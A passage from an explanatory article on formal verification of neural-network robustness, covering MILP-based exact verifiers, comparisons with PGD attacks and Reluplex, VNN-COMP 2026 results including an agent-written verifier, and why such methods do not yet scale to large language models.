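|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, provable bound | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Convolutional, provable bound | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Convolutional, provable bound | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Convolutional, provable bound | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
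| Two layers of 200, PGD examples | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |

The first four networks use the 4,804-ReLU architecture, and each was trained for the radius in its row. Adversarial error is one minus adversarial accuracy, so it includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

At ε = 0.1, PGD missed adversarial examples for 27 of 10,000 images. That is 11% of the images that the network classifies correctly and that have an adversarial example. At ε = 0.4, the share is 43%. The overall error rates from PGD and exact verification make the gap look smaller because both also count images the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

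The images PGD missed were mostly those whose nearest adversarial example lies only just within the permitted radius, where few starting points lead gradient descent to a misclassification. Tjeng and colleagues used a single random start per image, so an attack with more starts would have missed fewer. They also point out that a developer could cheat by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just within the radius, which would make it look robust to PGD.

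For two of the architectures in the table, verifying the whole test set took about 10 hours, roughly as long as training the network on one GPU. Each image is verified independently, so more processors reduce the time. The computation needed per image varies widely. On the 4,804-ReLU network trained with PGD examples, which is not in the table, at least half the images needed no branching, while the hardest took 50,360 nodes.

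The solver also affects precision and run time. Replacing Gurobi with the open-source solver Cbc widened the first row's exact 4.38% to a range of 4.30% to 4.82% and raised the mean time from 3.5 to 19 seconds per image. With GLPK, the range was 3.50% to 7.30% and the mean time was 36 seconds.

### Images that the solver left open

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested was a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude larger than any digit classifier that a complete verifier had handled before. Its adversarial error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is known only to be between 77.29% and 77.60%, because the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images. The network misclassifies nearly three-quarters of the images even without perturbation, so those needed no proof.

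The solver did much worse on the digit classifier with one layer of 500 neurons, where it could only place the adversarial error between 14.36% and 30.81%. An incomplete verifier built around the same relaxation as the training method had already proved 372 of the unsettled images robust. Counting those proofs lowers the upper bound to 27.09%, so a complete verifier with a time limit can miss proofs that an incomplete one finds.

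### Speed compared with Reluplex

Tjeng and colleagues also computed minimum l∞ distortions for small digit classifiers not trained for robustness. Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues had found the opposite, but they had given Gurobi very loose constants. The Reluplex times came from the earlier paper by Weng and colleagues, so different hardware may explain some of the speedup, but it could hardly explain a factor of 100.

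The exact distances also showed how much the incomplete verifiers of the time underestimated robustness on such networks. Under the l∞ distance, the best lower bound they proved was less than half the true minimum, so a network robust up to 0.1 would have received a certificate for less than 0.05.

### What the nearest adversarial examples revealed

An exact minimum distortion can be used to evaluate an attack or a defence, because no attack can succeed with less distortion. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used it for both in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They trained a digit classifier with 24 neurons per layer and 97% accuracy, then trained a second version on PGD examples. For ten images and all nine wrong labels, they first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to minimise the distance plus a penalty for missing the target label. They then used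 a binary search with Reluplex to find the true minimum to within 0.001.

| Training | Distance | Searches finished, of 90 | Attack's mean distance | Proven minimum, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| PGD examples | l∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary | l1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| PGD examples | l1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The l1 searches were harder partly because Reluplex cannot directly express an absolute value. Carlini and colleagues wrote it as |x| = max(0, 2x) − x, which adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. A MILP can encode the same distance without extra indicator variables.

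The l∞ minimums were about 12% below the distances that the attack found, so the attack was good but not optimal. In many individual cases the gap was 30% or 40%, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. A small first step towards the known nearest example fixed this, but random first steps did not help much. This suggests that the usual remedy of restarting PGD many times would not have found all the adversarial examples that PGD missed in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments.

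Training on PGD examples made the network more robust on average, raising the mean minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, on the 35 searches that finished for both networks. But in 7 of the 35, the nearest adversarial example moved closer to the original image, by 13% on average. These proofs cover only ten images on a tiny network, and only the cases that Reluplex could finish, so the factor of 4.2 may not carry over to other images or larger networks.

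Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the hardened network was so much easier to verify. They counted the ReLUs that switch state between each image and its nearest adversarial example and found no significant difference between the networks. But that count compares only two points per image, while a verifier must account for every neuron that might switch anywhere in the perturbation box. Their test therefore does not rule out that the hardened network was easier to verify because it had more stable neurons.

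### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP offers the broadest comparison of current tools. Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 tools on the regular track's 24 benchmarks, which contain 3,373 queries. Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost, and ten of the 13 tools ran on the one with 32 virtual processors and a 24 GB GPU. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, regardless of how many queries the benchmark contains, so the maximum score is 2,400.

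| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Use of MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | On smaller networks, with bounds from α-CROWN |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | One of several methods |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | None |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | None, but it solves LPs with Gurobi |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | For some branches of its own search |
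| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | None |

No tool relied on a MILP solver alone. When α,β-CROWN calls one, it uses the formulation of Tjeng and colleagues. The results are broken down by tool, not by method, so they do not show how many queries the MILP solvers settled.

The winner solved 94% of the queries. Nearly a third of all queries concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which raises this figure slightly. On the other 23 benchmarks together, the winner solved 91%.

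The organisers recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. NeuralSAT had 94, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers.

### Solved and unsolved benchmarks

On 13 of the 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved every query. Its 209 failures are concentrated in a few others. This table shows some of both kinds:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
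|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 0 |
| Seven layers of 250, digits and photographs | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 152 | 152 | 147 |
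| TinyImageNet, residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 | 35 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 33 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 36 | 22 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 0 |

In 2017, Reluplex took days on some of the 186 aircraft-network queries and never finished others. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

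On the traffic-sign networks, all 36 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any query. These networks use a sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1, instead of a ReLU.

ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN solved. This result looks too good to accept without confirmation from another tool. The benchmark's creators had already removed nearly every image for which a strong PGD attack succeeds, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 queries and had ten wrong answers or missing counterexamples on other benchmarks.

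### A verifier written by a coding agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded". It combines published methods such as bound propagation and MILP solving with a GPU branch-and-bound search that they describe as "maybe new". It beat every tool except α,β-CROWN. The tools it beat included nnenum, an older verifier from the same group, which finished eleventh.

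The competition provides some evidence that Vibecheck, a verifier whose code an AI agent wrote, is sound. On SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples, it found 39 counterexamples, proved 14 queries and left 7 open, without a penalty. The evidence is weaker on other benchmarks, where a false proof loses points only if another tool submits a valid counterexample.

### What a deliberately simple tool can do

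Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and leaves the query unresolved if all three fail. It never branches, and it ran on a machine without a GPU.

SuperSimple still solved 46% of the regular track. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced only 27% as many proofs. Branch and bound, cutting planes and MILP solvers therefore mostly add proofs. SuperSimple also solved 149 of 150 queries on a benchmark of malware classifiers, so that benchmark no longer separates good tools from simple ones.

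It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. This result is weak evidence about those networks in general, because the benchmark excluded every image that plain CROWN could verify. The share of queries solved in a competition depends heavily on such filters, so it is not an estimate of how many ordinary test images a tool could verify.

### Changes since 2025

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN also won that year, solving 2,575 of 2,699 regular-track queries (95%). The share was slightly lower in 2026 because the regular track was harder, having added the transformer, traffic-sign and several other benchmarks from the extended track.

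On benchmarks that appeared in both years, its results rose from 129 to 160 of 200 queries on CIFAR-100 and from 61 to 66 of 72 on an object detector, but fell from 125 to 123 of 200 on the vision transformers. Many of the queries change from year to year, so differences of a few queries mean little. Some other tools improved more, such as PyRAT, which rose from 40 to 163 of 194 on networks that manage databases and video streams.

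The 2025 results also give a reason to check reported proofs. The organisers first credited a tool called NNV with 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, far more than any other tool. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the results, accepting counterexamples within a tolerance of 10^-6, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV fell from first to last on that benchmark.

### A test on complete test sets

Competition queries are a selection, so tests on whole test sets are a useful complement. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, all products of the latest methods for training with provable bounds, and allowed 1,000 seconds per image. This is not a fully independent check, since Kaulen's university is among the institutions behind α,β-CROWN, but it covers far more images than the competition. The results that Ladner and colleagues give are:

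| Data and ε | Network | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

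The verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 queries. The 2,994 timeouts alone used up about 35 days of running time.

The timeouts also make it impossible to rank the first two networks. The standard network's true adversarial accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0%, the share of images proved robust, to 72.6%, and the wide network's anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust even though fewer of its images were proved, and finding out would require a stronger verifier.

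Kaulen then picked 60 of these queries for the competition, 18 of which had timed out. There α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck 33.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

Verifiers in the competition easily handled lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters but had difficulty with transformers a thousand times smaller. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input region into small boxes. VGG16 has even more parameters, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change, which leaves nearly all of its neurons stable.

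A larger perturbation radius ε makes more neurons unstable in a given network, so proofs get harder as ε grows. Once ε exceeds the minimum adversarial distortion, queries often become easy again because an attack succeeds. The hard queries are at intermediate radii, where bounds are too loose for a quick proof and adversarial examples are rare or absent.

How a network was trained can affect verification time more than the perturbation radius does. In Kaulen's test, the networks for ε = 8/255 timed out far less often than those for ε = 2/255, although their input boxes are four times as wide. The four convolutional digit classifiers of Tjeng and colleagues took between 3.5 and 7.3 seconds per image on average, with no clear trend from ε = 0.1 to 0.4. Training had made most neurons in each classifier stable at the radius used for that classifier.

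ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, isolates the effect of unstable neurons. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable neurons. To see how this is possible, take a neuron whose pre-activation z always lies between 1 and 3. Its output is always z, and so is

max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) + 2,

but this version has two unstable ReLUs in place of one stable one. The function, the radius and the correct answer are all unchanged, yet the query is harder. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the queries in a benchmark built this way. In 2026 it solved all 120 in a new version that also included the original networks, while SuperSimple solved 52.

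### One network, one region, one property

A certificate applies only to the exact weights that were verified, so it does not cover the network after the developer fine-tunes it or rounds its weights to save memory.

A verification result also applies to only one input region, which can be very small. In one competition benchmark, which models a camera moving through a room, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 queries, but the permitted movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. An adversarial accuracy of 95.62% on MNIST summarises separate results for 10,000 boxes. It does not prove anything about a new handwritten digit, although it is good statistical evidence if that digit comes from the same source as the MNIST digits.

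Tools can verify larger regions when the network has few inputs. In a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables, the properties must hold throughout the permitted range of states. Five of the tools solved at least 11 of the 12 queries, and three of those, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT, solved all 12.

Finally, a certificate covers only one property. A proof that an aircraft network never outputs "clear of conflict" in some situation does not show whether the turn the network recommends is a good one. The competition's new query format can also express properties that relate several networks or several runs of one network, but someone still has to specify each property.

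### The distance to current large models

VGG16, from 2014, has 138 million parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion, about 1,300 times as many. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released for download in 2025, has about a trillion. Large language models are transformers, so a fairer comparison is with the transformers in the competition, which have about 70,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. Even on these, the winner failed on 77 of 200 queries at ε = 1/255.

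Size is only part of the problem. The MILP encoding is exact for piecewise-linear functions, and several parts of a typical large language model are not piecewise linear:

- Attention multiplies pairs of vectors that both depend on the input, whereas a MILP can multiply a variable only by a constant. It then applies softmax and multiplies the result by a third vector that depends on the input.
- Layer normalisation divides by a quantity computed from the current activations. Batch normalisation divides by a constant, and the designers of the transformer benchmark swapped it in to make verification easier.
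- Most recent models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and many also multiply two activations together.

A verifier can enclose each of these functions between piecewise-linear bounds, but the method is then no longer complete, and the bounds loosen with every layer.

A MILP could represent the choice of each word in a text with indicator variables, but a language model generates an answer one token at a time and feeds each token back in, so encoding a 500-token answer would take 500 linked copies of the network. Nobody knows how to write "the answer is harmless" as linear conditions on the model's outputs, either.

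Today people can verify a small network attached to a larger one, as in the competition's sentence classifiers. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Each query uses the smallest box that contains the numbers for many generated rewordings of a sentence. The verifier has to show that the small network gives the same answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs do not cover the language model. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.
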